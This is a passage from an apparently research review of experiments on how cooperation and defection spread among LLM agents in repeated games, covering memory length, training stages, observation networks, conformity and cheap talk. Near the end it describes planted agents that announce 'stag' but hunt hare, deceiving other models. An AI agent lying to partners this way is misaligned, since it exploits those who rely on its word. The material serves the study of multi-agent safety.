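Even these estimates are uncertain, because the main experiment included the same all-short groups and recorded 43.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 74.0 per cent for Gemma. With those figures as the baseline, the two falls become 5.8 and 10.1 points. The long-memory agents could also react to their partner, unlike fixed defectors.

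A similar test with pairs in the Trust Game found larger effects for some models. With a long-memory partner, the short-memory agent's cooperation fell from 52 to 32 per cent for Llama 3.3 and from 51 to 38 per cent for Gemma, but rose from 38 to 41 per cent for Mistral. These changes may partly reflect the game's two roles, which have different payoffs. The short-memory agent always played the first role, while the baseline averages both.

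### How further training changes the effect of memory

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training affects this response to longer records. The experiment used seven families of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. A base model has learned to predict text. A fine-tuned model has also trained on examples of good answers, and an aligned model has had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds with a record of either 2 or 40 rounds.

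Across six two-action games, lengthening the record lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in fine-tuned models and 10.9 in aligned models. In six of the seven model families, cooperation fell more in both the fine-tuned and aligned models than in the base model. The exception was InternLM2, where it fell by 7.6 points in the base model and 2.8 in the aligned model.

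The first three columns below are averages of the published results for repeated play with a 40-round record. The last two are the cooperation rate of aligned models minus that of fine-tuned models, in percentage points.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Aligned minus fine-tuned, one-shot | Aligned minus fine-tuned, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 58.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 | +8.6 | −0.8 |
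| Common-pool resource | 64.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation Prisoner's Dilemma | 53.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 75.6 | 46.9 | 39.7 | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | 86.8 | 76.4 | 78.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Traveler's Dilemma (size of claim, 0 to 100) | 39.5 | 67.1 | 61.6 | +2.5 | −5.5 |

In the common-pool game, players cooperate by taking less from a shared resource. In Assurance, a three-player Stag Hunt, the later stages stayed closer to the base models than in any other two-action game in this table, perhaps because cooperating is the best reply when enough other players cooperate. In a three-player Trust Game, base models again cooperated most, and the gap between aligned and fine-tuned models was −3.9 in one-shot play and +0.2 in repeated play.

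In the Public Goods Game, the common-pool game and the Volunteer's Dilemma, aligned models cooperated more than fine-tuned ones in a single decision but less in repeated play. A safety test based on one decision could therefore misjudge which models cooperate more when play is repeated. However, results varied widely across the seven model families, and all seven showed a shift in this direction only in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

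The base models are also an odd baseline, because their behaviour barely changed with the payoffs. In the Public Goods Game, three of them contributed more than 98 per cent of the time at every return per token from 0.4 to 0.8, and the base version of Mistral contributed 48 or 49 per cent of the time. If they had been weighing the payoffs, doubling the return should have changed how often they contributed. Some of the apparent growth in the effect of memory may therefore only reflect that trained models respond to the game.

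### Whether feedback from partners explains the difference

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents' reactions to one another may amplify a small change in each agent. For example, suppose a model cooperates 95 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 20 per cent after its partner defects. If two copies play each other and respond only to the other's last move, they settle at 80 per cent cooperation. If training lowers both rates by 5 points, they settle at 60 per cent. Against a scripted partner that cooperates half the time, the same change would lower the model's cooperation by only 5 points.

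The self-play experiments in *COOPSHIFT* can't isolate this feedback, because changing the training stage changes all the players at once. In a separate test, fine-tuned and aligned models received the same saved records from Public Goods Games and made one decision. When the prompt said that play would probably continue, showing the record lowered contributions by 16.3 points in fine-tuned models and 22.0 in aligned ones. Live feedback cannot account for that gap. When the prompt said that the round was the last, the order reversed, with falls of 15.7 and 12.0 points, but the uncertainty range for this change included zero. The test also left out base models, although most of the average increase in the memory effect occurred between the base and fine-tuned stages.

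Researchers could measure feedback by replaying a partner's moves from an earlier game, so that the partner cannot react. If aligned models' cooperation falls much more with live partners than with replayed ones, feedback causes the extra drop.

### Defection when the end is near

Selfish players should defect in a round they know is the last, because no one can retaliate afterwards. Everyone can anticipate this, so the threat of retaliation also fails in the second-to-last round. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so selfish players should defect from the start. Players can all reason this way at the same time, before anyone has defected.

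In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play a Public Goods Game that the agents knew would last ten rounds. The groups ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and declined as the agents converged on defection. The experiment can't show that the approaching end caused the decline, because it had six to ten runs per condition and no groups that didn't know when the game would end.

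The convergence also does not show that agents followed one another, because even independent agents can agree more often as defection becomes common. If three agents each independently cooperate half the time, they all make the same choice in 25 per cent of rounds. If each cooperates 10 per cent of the time, they do so in 73 per cent.

The Qwen3-235B agents that stopped contributing in the last round of the climate-policy game chose at the same time, so none could have copied another's move in that round. But an agent may defect because it expects the others to, which makes its choice depend on them even though it hasn't seen their moves.

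Telling models that a round is the last does not always make them defect. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues gave models identical scripted records of play and told them either that the current round was the last or that another was 99 per cent likely. Contributions in the Public Goods Game were 73.7 per cent when the round was the last and 73.2 per cent when another was likely. In the last round, restraint in the common-pool game was 15 points lower, but claims in the Traveler's Dilemma, where higher claims are more cooperative, were 13 points higher. These figures are averages over small models, including base models, and a single decision may not show how behaviour changes as a known end approaches.

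Agents may defect because the game is about to end or because another agent has defected. To separate these causes, an experimenter could vary the game's length and the timing of a planted defection independently. Some groups would know that the game lasts 10 rounds, some would know that it lasts 20, and some would not know its length. In each of these conditions, a planted agent would defect in round 3, in round 7 or not at all. Defection caused by the approaching end should come later in the longer game, while defection that spreads should come at least one round after the planted defection.

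### How a longer memory could limit the damage

A longer record can also stop defection from spreading, because it helps an agent distinguish a persistent defector from a cooperator who made a mistake. Suppose one partner in ten always defects and the rest defect by accident in 10 per cent of rounds. After one defection, the chance that the partner is a persistent defector is 53 per cent. After two defections in a row it is 92 per cent, and after three it is 99 per cent.

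An agent that can see the last five rounds can follow a rule of retaliating only when its partner has defected in at least three of them. It would still respond to a persistent defector after three rounds, but it would punish an ordinary partner in fewer than 1 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent under tit-for-tat. This works only if the agent can recognise each partner and treat them separately.

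A record of who gave what could help even in a shared pool. In the earlier four-player example, the ordinary players could use it to trace the decline to the defector and stop lowering their contributions at 13.3 tokens each, instead of lowering them further in response to one another's cuts.

The record-replacement experiment in *The Memory Curse* offers indirect support, since a long history of cooperation made several models more cooperative despite what they saw in the latest rounds. However, neither that paper nor *COOPSHIFT* placed a persistent defector among cooperative partners in live play, so their results don't show whether agents with long records would keep cooperating with the rest of the group.

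A suitable experiment would have four agents play separate Prisoner's Dilemmas with one another. One planted agent would always defect, another would cooperate except for occasional scripted mistakes, and the two ordinary agents would see 2, 10 or 40 past rounds. Each record length would need its own comparison groups, in which an ordinary agent replaces the persistent defector, because memory changes cooperation even without a planted defector. The experimenters would count the ordinary agents' defections against each partner separately. If longer memory helps agents identify the persistent defector, they should defect more against it and less against everyone else. If longer memory only makes agents retaliate for longer, they should also defect more against the partner who makes mistakes. A version in which agents contribute to a shared pool could compare records that list each player's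 contributions with records that give only the total.

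## Who can see whose past actions

Experimenters decide whose actions an agent's record covers, as well as how far back it goes. In a shared pool, an agent's payoff depends on what everyone contributes, but the agent may learn only the total or also what particular players gave. The interaction network is who plays with whom, and the observation network is who can see whose past actions. In a two-player game, the two networks are the same. In a larger group, an operator can change one without changing the other, for example by hiding individual contributions while keeping the pool's rules the same.

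An agent that sees only total contributions can tell that they have fallen, but not whether one player stopped contributing or everyone gave a little less. Hiding individual actions might slow the spread of defection, because agents cannot identify a particular player to copy, but it also protects defectors from blame.

### Earnings with more and fewer observation links

Ilami and Heydari varied only which agents could see each other's past actions. Ten copies of one small model played six games for 20 rounds each, without exchanging messages. After every round, each agent learned an anonymous result for the whole group, such as the pool's total. The researchers then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its earnings. They drew the links at random, fixed them after the first round, and compared seven numbers of links, from none to the maximum of 90. Each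 condition had 12 runs. Including further tests of the links' layout and timing, there were 1,080 runs.

These are the group's average total earnings for four of the seven amounts. Each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before.

| Game | No links | 25 links | 70 links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1823 | 1976 | 2014 | 2031 |
| Number guessing | −8640 | −7545 | −6239 | −5665 |
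| Stag Hunt | 2082 | 1857 | 2411 | 2408 |
| Public Goods Game | 9299 | 8735 | 6204 | 5514 |
| Threshold game | 3628 | 3482 | 3572 | 2793 |
| Congestion game | 192 | 196 | 154 | 125 |

In the discovery game, an agent can pay to find out what an unknown option is worth, and others can learn from its result. In number guessing, the agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden target, and the score is how far off the total is. More links helped in both games but made no clear difference in the Stag Hunt, where the agents mostly cooperated without them.

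In the Public Goods Game, agents contributed the most when there were no links between them. The group gets back five tokens for each one contributed, so contributions can be calculated from the group's earnings. Agents gave an average of about 13 of their 20 tokens a round without links, and about 6 when everyone could see everyone else's past actions.

In the threshold game, a project pays nothing until the agents have together put in 800 tokens, and then pays the group 400 tokens in every remaining round. Earnings fell from 3628 with no links to 3057 with 40, recovered to 3572 with 70, and dropped to 2793 with all 90. A group that never contributed would earn about 2566, so agents with full visibility gained little from the project. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links both spread free riding and help agents to push together for the threshold, and that the second effect outweighs the first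 only at around 70 links. The recovery may also be due to chance, since results varied about four times as much between runs in this middle range, and earnings were only 2728 or 2935 when the experimenters spread the same amount of information unevenly over the rounds.

The agents did badly throughout in the congestion game, where each chooses whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. If all ten had stayed at home in every round, the group would have earned about 128, slightly more than it did with full visibility.

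Ilami and Heydari conclude that making past actions visible spreads whatever behaviour the agents find attractive, which helps the group in some games and harms it in others. They base this on six games, which is a small sample for such a rule, and only one of the six rewards agents for avoiding what the others do.

### Why copying alone does not explain the fall

To describe how behaviour travels along the links, Ilami and Heydari use a standard model of imitation:

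a(t+1) = ηθ**1** + [(1 − η − κ)I + κM] a(t).

Here a(t) is the list of all the agents' actions in round t. The target θ is the action towards which the group's feedback pulls everyone, and η (eta) is the strength of that pull. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, which gives every agent the same target. M is a table with one row for each agent, which spreads a total weight of 1 equally over the players that the agent can see. Kappa, κ, is the strength of imitation. I is the identity matrix, which picks out the agent's own last action. For a single agent, the equation amounts to

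next action = η × target + κ × average of the visible players + (1 − η − κ) × own last action.

Suppose an agent gave 15 tokens, the players it can see gave 5 on average, and the target is 10. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.4, it next gives 1 + 2 + 7.5 = 10.5 tokens.

This kind of imitation makes agents more alike, but it doesn't make them less generous on average. If three agents who all see one another give 20, 10 and 0 tokens, then with κ = 0.5 and no pull from feedback, they next give 12.5, 10 and 7.5, and the average is still 10. A low target would bring the average down, but the strength of imitation wouldn't change how fast it fell. Ilami and Heydari call the equation a caricature and rely on the experiments to determine the direction of the effect.

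Something else must therefore have lowered contributions when agents could see more. The agents might follow low contributors more readily than high ones. If the three agents in the example copied only players who gave less than they did, they would next give 12.5, 5 and 0, and the average would fall to about 5.8. The Zurich students who filled in tables of contributions were mildly biased in this way. But the agents could also have reacted to the longer prompt, whatever numbers it contained. One control would be to list contributions from an unrelated group.

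Matching the group's average doesn't explain the result either. Even with no links, every agent saw the pool's total, so it could subtract its own contribution to find what the others gave. An agent that matched this average, like the players in the earlier four-player example, would have behaved the same with and without links.

### The direct test of imitation

Ilami and Heydari estimated how strongly agents respond to the players they can see. In the Public Goods Game, when the visible players' average contribution was 10 tokens lower, an agent's next contribution was about 3.8 tokens lower (a coefficient of 0.38). The coefficient for hidden players was close to zero. The links were mostly random and the agents were identical, so the visible players should not have differed systematically from the hidden ones. Seeing them therefore probably caused the change.

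The coefficients for visible players were also positive in the Stag Hunt, the threshold game (0.49), number guessing (0.49) and the discovery game (0.16). In the congestion game the coefficient was negative (−0.10), which Ilami and Heydari take as evidence that agents avoid others when the game rewards it.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents moved away from the hidden players much more strongly than from the visible ones (a coefficient of −0.46). They could do this because everyone learned the total attendance. An agent that saw about half the group and reacted only to the total would avoid visible and hidden players about equally. The agents avoided visible players much less, which suggests that they kept away from crowds but still partly copied the individuals they saw. If so, the payoffs shaped how agents used the total, while the links encouraged imitation even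 where it did not benefit them.

### Four layouts with the same number of links

Ilami and Heydari compared four network layouts, each with 40 links, or four per agent on average. The hub layout gives a few agents many links, while the regular layout gives every agent four. In the expander, information from any agent soon reaches the rest. The barbell has two tightly linked clusters with few links between them. The second column gives the spectral gap, which measures how fast differences even out across a network when each agent averages over the agents it sees.

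| Layout | Spectral gap | Public Goods Game | Threshold game | Congestion game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.34 | 8870 | 3567 | 163 |
| Expander | 0.40 | 8032 | 3425 | 151 |
| Regular | 0.44 | 8761 | 3135 | 124 |
| Barbell | 0.07 | 6189 | 3110 | 110 |

The barbell did worst in all three games, with losses of 13 to 33 per cent compared with the best layout. In the other three games, the layout made little or no difference.

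Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settles into low contributions and gets too little information across the bridge to correct them. However, every agent saw the pool's total each round, so they all had some information about the whole group. Slow mixing doesn't explain the other rankings either. The regular layout has the largest spectral gap, yet in the threshold game its agents earned about as little as the barbell's. The barbell clearly differs from the other layouts only in the Public Goods Game, where its agents gave about 7 tokens a round and those in the other layouts gave 11 to 12. If low contributions became entrenched within clusters, the two clusters in a run should often have settled at different levels, but group earnings can't show whether they did.

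The result appears to contradict an idea from evolutionary game theory, that clusters protect cooperation because cooperators who mostly meet one another earn more than defectors elsewhere. Ilami and Heydari explain the difference by noting that their agents do not copy whoever earns most. A simpler explanation is that all ten agents received the same share of the pool, so a cluster of generous agents could not keep the benefits of its generosity. Clusters may still protect cooperation when they limit who agents interact with, and not just whose actions they see.

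### Adding a planted defector

All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters and 12 runs per condition. Ilami and Heydari measured how agents responded to ordinary variation in one another's behaviour, and did not plant a defector. Agents could respond differently to a player that never contributes.

Their estimate of 0.38 for the Public Goods Game gives a rough idea of how visibility changes a defector's effect. Suppose a planted defector gives nothing where an ordinary agent would have given 13 tokens. An agent that sees only the defector would lower its next contribution by 0.38 × 13, or about 4.9 tokens. An agent that sees all nine others would lower it by only about 0.5, because the defector makes up a ninth of what it sees. If each agent has one random link, about one agent sees the defector, and with full visibility all nine do, so the group's next total falls by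 about 4.9 tokens in both cases. More links would spread the effect of one defector more evenly without making it larger, unless agents pay special attention to the lowest contributor.

A planted defector also lowers the pool's total, which everyone sees. To separate the effect of seeing the defector's contributions from the effect of seeing a lower total, experimenters could plant two agents in every group, one that always gives nothing and one that always gives 20 tokens. Their combined contribution would then be the same in every group. In some groups the ordinary agents would see only the planted defector's contributions, in others only the planted contributor's, and in others neither's. Any difference between these groups in what the ordinary agents gave would come from whose contributions they could see.

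### Best replies on an interaction network

In Ilami and Heydari's games, everyone plays with everyone. Economists have mostly studied networks in which players both play with their neighbours and see what they do, so a neighbour's action affects a player's payoffs as well as setting an example. In *Contagion* (Morris, 2000), each member of an infinite population chooses one of two actions, uses it against all neighbours, and in every round makes the best reply to what they did in the previous round. An action is the best reply once at least a share q of a player's neighbours choose it. Each network has a contagion threshold, and an action can spread from a finite group to the whole population only if its q is no higher than that threshold.

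In the Stag Hunt with Chang and colleagues' payoffs, hunting stag (cooperating) is the better choice when more than two thirds of a player's neighbours cooperate. Cooperating therefore has a q of 2/3, and hunting hare (defecting) has a q of 1/3. On a line, everyone has two neighbours, so one defector makes up half of a player's neighbours, which is enough to make the player defect too. Cooperation spreads to a player only if both neighbours cooperate.

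A group of cooperators on the line shrinks from both ends. If 100 stag hunters in a row have hare hunters on either side of the group, the player at each end of the group has only one cooperating neighbour and switches to hunting hare. The next two switch a round later, and after 50 rounds none are left. Planted agents that always cooperate would convert only players with a planted agent on each side, so converting the whole line would take a planted agent in every second position.

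An earlier example showed a permanent defector converting a ring of eleven players in five rounds. Even a single lapse does lasting damage. Here, the player in the middle hunts hare once by mistake (H) and everyone, including that player, then makes the best reply:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 | Player 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stag | stag | stag | H | stag | stag | stag |
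| 2 | stag | stag | H | stag | H | stag | stag |
| 3 | stag | H | stag | H | stag | H | stag |
| 4 | H | stag | H | stag | H | stag | H |

The player who made the mistake returns to stag in round 2, but by then both neighbours have switched to hare. Defection spreads around the ring in both directions, and the players it has passed alternate between stag and hare, much as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake. In a ring of eleven, the two waves of defection meet on the far side, and ten rounds after the mistake everyone hunts hare permanently.

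If the same eleven players all play with one another, cooperation ends only when at least four make a mistake in the same round. With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake per player, this happens in about 3 rounds in a million, whereas at least one mistake occurs in about one round in ten. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, analysed this difference for large populations whose members occasionally try the other action. These trials push players towards the risk-dominant action (here, hare), which is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either. Ellison found that when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, play in a large population depends mostly on how it began, but when players interact in small sets of neighbours, the push towards the risk-dominant action may decide the outcome.

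Spread is not inevitable on every network. This table applies Morris's contagion thresholds to the same Stag Hunt:

| Interaction network | Contagion threshold | Can hare spread (q = 1/3)? | Can stag spread (q = 2/3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | yes | no |
| Grid, four nearest neighbours | 1/4 | no | no |
| Grid, eight surrounding neighbours | 3/8 | yes | no |
| Row of fully connected groups of five, each player linked to one in each adjacent group | 1/6 | no | no |
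| Hierarchy, three subordinates each | 1/4 | no | no |

No network has a threshold above 1/2, so stag can never take over by best replies from a small start. Hare can, but only where players at the edge of its spread have enough hare-hunting neighbours. On the grid with four neighbours per player, a player next to a region of hare hunters usually has only one of them as a neighbour, which is too few. Adding the diagonal neighbours raises this to three in eight, which is enough for hare to spread.

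In the row of groups, each member has four neighbours inside the group and two outside. If a whole adjacent group switches to hunting hare, only one of the member's six neighbours has changed, so the member keeps hunting stag. Morris measures a group's cohesion by the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. Cohesion protects cooperation here, but it also makes a group of defectors harder for cooperative neighbours to convert.

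Two sets of experiments with people fit the contrast between closed groups and open networks. *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) used a three-player coordination game in which one outcome paid everyone more and the other was risk-dominant. Fixed groups soon settled on the higher-paying outcome, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually reached the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* likewise reports that people coordinated less on the higher-paying outcome around a circle than in closed groups, and that the number of neighbours each person had on the circle made no difference in the long run.

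None of this applies directly to the linear Public Goods Game, where withholding is the best reply whatever the neighbours do. If defection spreads through a network in that game, it spreads by retaliation or imitation.

### People on networks

*Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) describes an online public goods game with 24 players. In each of ten rounds, every player had 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Players shared the proceeds of their contribution with five neighbours, whose contributions they could see. The researchers compared five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, to a random network, in which few were.

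The layout made no significant difference to contributions. To find out why, Suri and Watts planted four computer players that always gave everything or always gave nothing, placed so that nearly every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour. The planted contributors raised other people's contributions, and the planted defectors lowered them by about as much. Clustering made neighbours behave more alike around both defectors and contributors, so it did not change the average contribution.

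Suri and Watts ran a further 20 experiments to test whether planted contributors influenced people beyond their direct neighbours. They put the four contributors in two adjacent pairs, which left some people two steps away. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given without planted players. People next to two planted contributors gave less than people next to one, though still more than people next to none, which suggests that very generous neighbours tempt some people to free ride.

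*Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2009) had reached a different conclusion from data on earlier public goods experiments in which people changed groups between rounds. It found influence up to three steps away. In a version where players could punish one another, if one person gave an extra unit, someone linked to them only through two other people gave 0.06 units more three rounds later. The influence of direct partners lasted four or five rounds.

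The two findings may be compatible, because influence over several steps should be small. Suppose people adjust their contribution by half of any change in their five neighbours' average. A planted player who gives 5 points more than an ordinary player raises that average by 1, so each neighbour gives 0.5 more. Someone two steps away who has one of these neighbours sees an average 0.1 higher and gives 0.05 more. Suri and Watts could easily have missed a change that small in 20 experiments. Fowler and Christakis could estimate small effects by pooling many individual decisions, but did not control what anyone contributed. Partners in their data also kept changing, so people had no reason to save a response for a particular neighbour.

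The more important gap for the spread of defection is that Suri and Watts tested the effect of distance only with planted contributors. When they planted defectors, almost everyone on the network was next to one, so the defectors' effects at one and two steps can't be separated.

Selfishness may also spread more easily than cooperation when people can change partners. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that selfishness remained contagious on networks with changing links, while people's decisions to start cooperating did not depend on what their neighbours did. They suggest that cooperators still retaliate, but that defectors have reason to cooperate even among other defectors, because cooperating attracts new partners. Even so, changing links can sustain cooperation overall. Rand (2011) reports that cooperation declined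 on fixed networks and on networks reshuffled every round, but stayed high when people could often drop defectors and link to cooperators. In that case, people could use what they saw of others' past actions to avoid defectors as well as copy them.

### Copying without a payoff for it

The agents in these games may have reasons to follow one another that a payoff table leaves out, such as expectations about later rounds. Experiments without a game remove most of those reasons. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions, such as favouring cats or dogs, or gun rights or gun control. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and named the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and nothing to gain from agreeing.

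Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all choices followed one formula. If m is the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, the probability that an agent chooses A is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β (beta) measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning towards A. With β = 2 and no leaning, an agent that sees a 60 to 40 majority for A chooses A 69 per cent of the time. The majority therefore grows, whereas the averaging in Ilami and Heydari's equation would only preserve it. If agents respond to contributions in the same S-shaped way, a slight majority of low contributors could lower contributions across a whole group. Nobody has yet tested this formula in a social dilemma.

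A strong majority can also keep agents supporting a view they would not otherwise favour. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 12 per cent of the time when four in five of the others support B. Groups can stay in such a state for a long time if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough. That was the case for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

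De Marzo and colleagues then added planted agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Thirty-five planted agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to the opposite view on how to classify sex and gender, and the group kept that view after they were removed. Even 225 planted agents had no lasting effect on views about renewable energy. No agent remembered the planted ones. Where the change persisted, the ordinary agents kept it going because each saw what the others now supported. Hu and colleagues tested for lasting change by moving one agent to a group of strangers, which would miss this kind of persistence.

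De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes collective misalignment, meaning that a group settles on the opposite of the view it reaches when opinions start evenly split. Neither view has to be harmful, and an agent loses nothing by stating a different opinion. An agent in a game may conform less because it has payoffs and instructions to weigh against the majority.

The number of agents can affect which behaviour takes hold. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each chose one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. This game does reward copying, but neither word earns more points than the other. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. For larger groups, the researchers simulated the agents using each model's probability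 of choosing each word given each possible memory.

In small groups, chance events early on could decide which word won. In large enough groups, the same word nearly always won, but the size needed ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winner was not always the word that agents preferred when tested alone. Llama agents tested alone favoured the first word of one pair, but groups of six or more settled on the second. Flint and colleagues also found that models with almost the same initial preference could settle on opposite words. A result from ten agents, such as Ilami and Heydari's, may therefore not hold for a hundred, even with the same model and payoffs.

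In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied how different models influence each other. Seven models classified short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and explanation and decided again. The researchers repeated each decision ten times to measure how much this raised the probability of the model choosing the other's answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increase was above 0.5 for most pairs.

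The size of the shift depended more on the model that received the answer than on the one that gave it. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 3 27B shifted by an average of 0.89, although when working alone it had always given the same answer for 99.95 per cent of the texts. The smaller gpt-oss-20b shifted by only 0.28. In 7 to 15 per cent of encounters, depending on the task, the receiving model moved further towards its own answer. Laustsen and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B shifted more when the other model was not a copy of itself, while gpt-oss-20b shifted less.

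Changing an answer after reading a good explanation can be sensible, so these shifts are not all imitation, and classifying a text is very different from betraying a partner. But if models differ this much in how readily they follow a defector, letting Gemma see the defector's past actions could do far more damage than letting gpt-oss-20b see them. Testing ten identical agents can't reveal such differences.

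## What messages between agents change

An agent that sees what others did in earlier rounds still has to guess what they will do next, but messages let agents tell one another what they plan to do. Economists call messages cheap talk if they do not bind the sender and sending them does not change the payoffs. Cheap talk can therefore affect play only by changing what agents expect of one another or what they want.

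### What talk can achieve in each game

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises the theory. Players may always ignore cheap talk. If nobody listens, senders have no reason to choose their words carefully, so their messages aren't worth listening to. But messages can carry information when the players' interests overlap enough.

In a Stag Hunt, the players' interests overlap a good deal. With Chang and colleagues' payoffs, a player should hunt stag if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If two players each put that chance at one half, both will hunt hare and get 2 points each instead of 4. If each announces "stag" and believes the other, both hunt stag, and neither gains by breaking its word. But the announcement is not fully credible, because a player who intends to hunt hare would also announce "stag". It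 gets 3 points if the partner hunts stag and only 2 if the partner hunts hare. In versions where a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, a hare hunter gains nothing from this lie, so the announcement is easier to believe.

In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. Each player benefits if the other cooperates, so even a player that plans to defect has a reason to make the promise, and a selfish player that believes it still does best by defecting. The same holds for the linear Public Goods Game. Promises can matter to an agent that prefers to cooperate with cooperators, or in repeated play, where the threat of retaliation gives players a reason to keep their word. In a repeated game between two tit-for-tat players, a player that defects by accident could also say so, which might prevent a cycle of retaliation.

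In Chicken, both drivers want to announce that they will not swerve, but if both do, they still haven't settled who yields. An agreement about who yields would hold, because neither could gain by breaking it. Players could also use messages to reach an agreement that holds in the 16-player threshold game described earlier, which needs eight contributors. If they agree on exactly eight names, each of the eight knows that the project fails without its contribution.

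### Informing, persuading and deceiving

A message can spread defection by informing, persuading or deceiving the agent that receives it. The sender can truthfully announce that it will hunt hare, or report that a third agent did. It can argue for defecting without changing the recipient's beliefs about the other agents. Or it can trick the recipient into cooperating with a defector, which may make the recipient distrust later promises from everyone.

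To isolate the effect of persuasion, experimenters can compare a planted agent that argues for its choice with one that only states it. To isolate the effect of deception, they can compare a defector that lies about its plans with one that announces them truthfully.

### A planted agent that announces "stag" and hunts hare

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, planted liars in a four-player Stag Hunt. "Byzantine" is a computer science term for a component that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word and then chose an action. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing. Hare hunters always got 3. Each liar was a short program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. The main experiment used Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 as the other players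 and ran 20 games per condition.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary agents that hunted stag in each round.

| Planted agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One liar | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two liars | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One liar that hunts hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

The whole group hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds without a liar and in no rounds with one liar. The zero follows from the rules, because one hare hunter is enough to spoil the hunt. The more informative result is how the other agents' choices changed. From round 2 onwards, ordinary agents hunted stag 87 per cent of the time without a liar and 38 per cent with one, so defection spread by about 49 percentage points. With two liars, it spread by 58 points.

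Most of this is a sensible response, because hunting stag earns nothing while one player keeps hunting hare. The result was more worrying when the liar hunted hare only half the time. If the three ordinary agents had all kept hunting stag, each could have expected 5 points a round, which is more than a hare is worth. Instead, their cooperation fell to 48 per cent, and they earned an average of 2.37. The spread of defection therefore lost them points, although they didn't know how often the liar would defect.

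Models differed in how they reacted to a constant liar. El Mir and colleagues counted how often an agent hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal. DeepSeek did so in all 19 of its games as an ordinary player and Mixtral in all 13, but Llama did so in only 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15. Altogether, ordinary agents went back to hunting stag at least once in 23 of 60 cases. DeepSeek and Mixtral, which gave up on the stag, earned 2.42 points a round, while Llama and Qwen, which usually persisted, earned 0.45.

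In further groups, GPT-4o counted as having switched for good in all 27 of its games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 17. The GPT-4o count overstates the liar's influence, because in 12 of those games GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. These tendencies also depend on the group. In a separate test with six players, GPT-4o switched for good in 5 of 16 games and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 14.

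The experiment doesn't show what the lie itself contributed, because no planted agent hunted hare and said so. An honest defector might have spread defection faster, because agents that heard "hare" in round 1 could have switched at once instead of losing a round first. Lies may also have kept some agents cooperating for longer. In the last round of one game, Qwen wrote that the repeated cooperative words might indicate "a growing trust among the players", although the liar had hunted hare four times in a row.

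### Who can message whom

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who received whose words, this time without a liar. In a ring, each agent saw only the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one agent at the hub saw everyone's words and the others saw only the hub's. Some groups learned about the restriction and others did not. The percentages of agents hunting stag were:

| Who sees whose words | Agents know the layout | Agents don't know |
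|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone's | 82 | 100 |
| Ring | 35 | 100 |
| Star | 24 | 88 |

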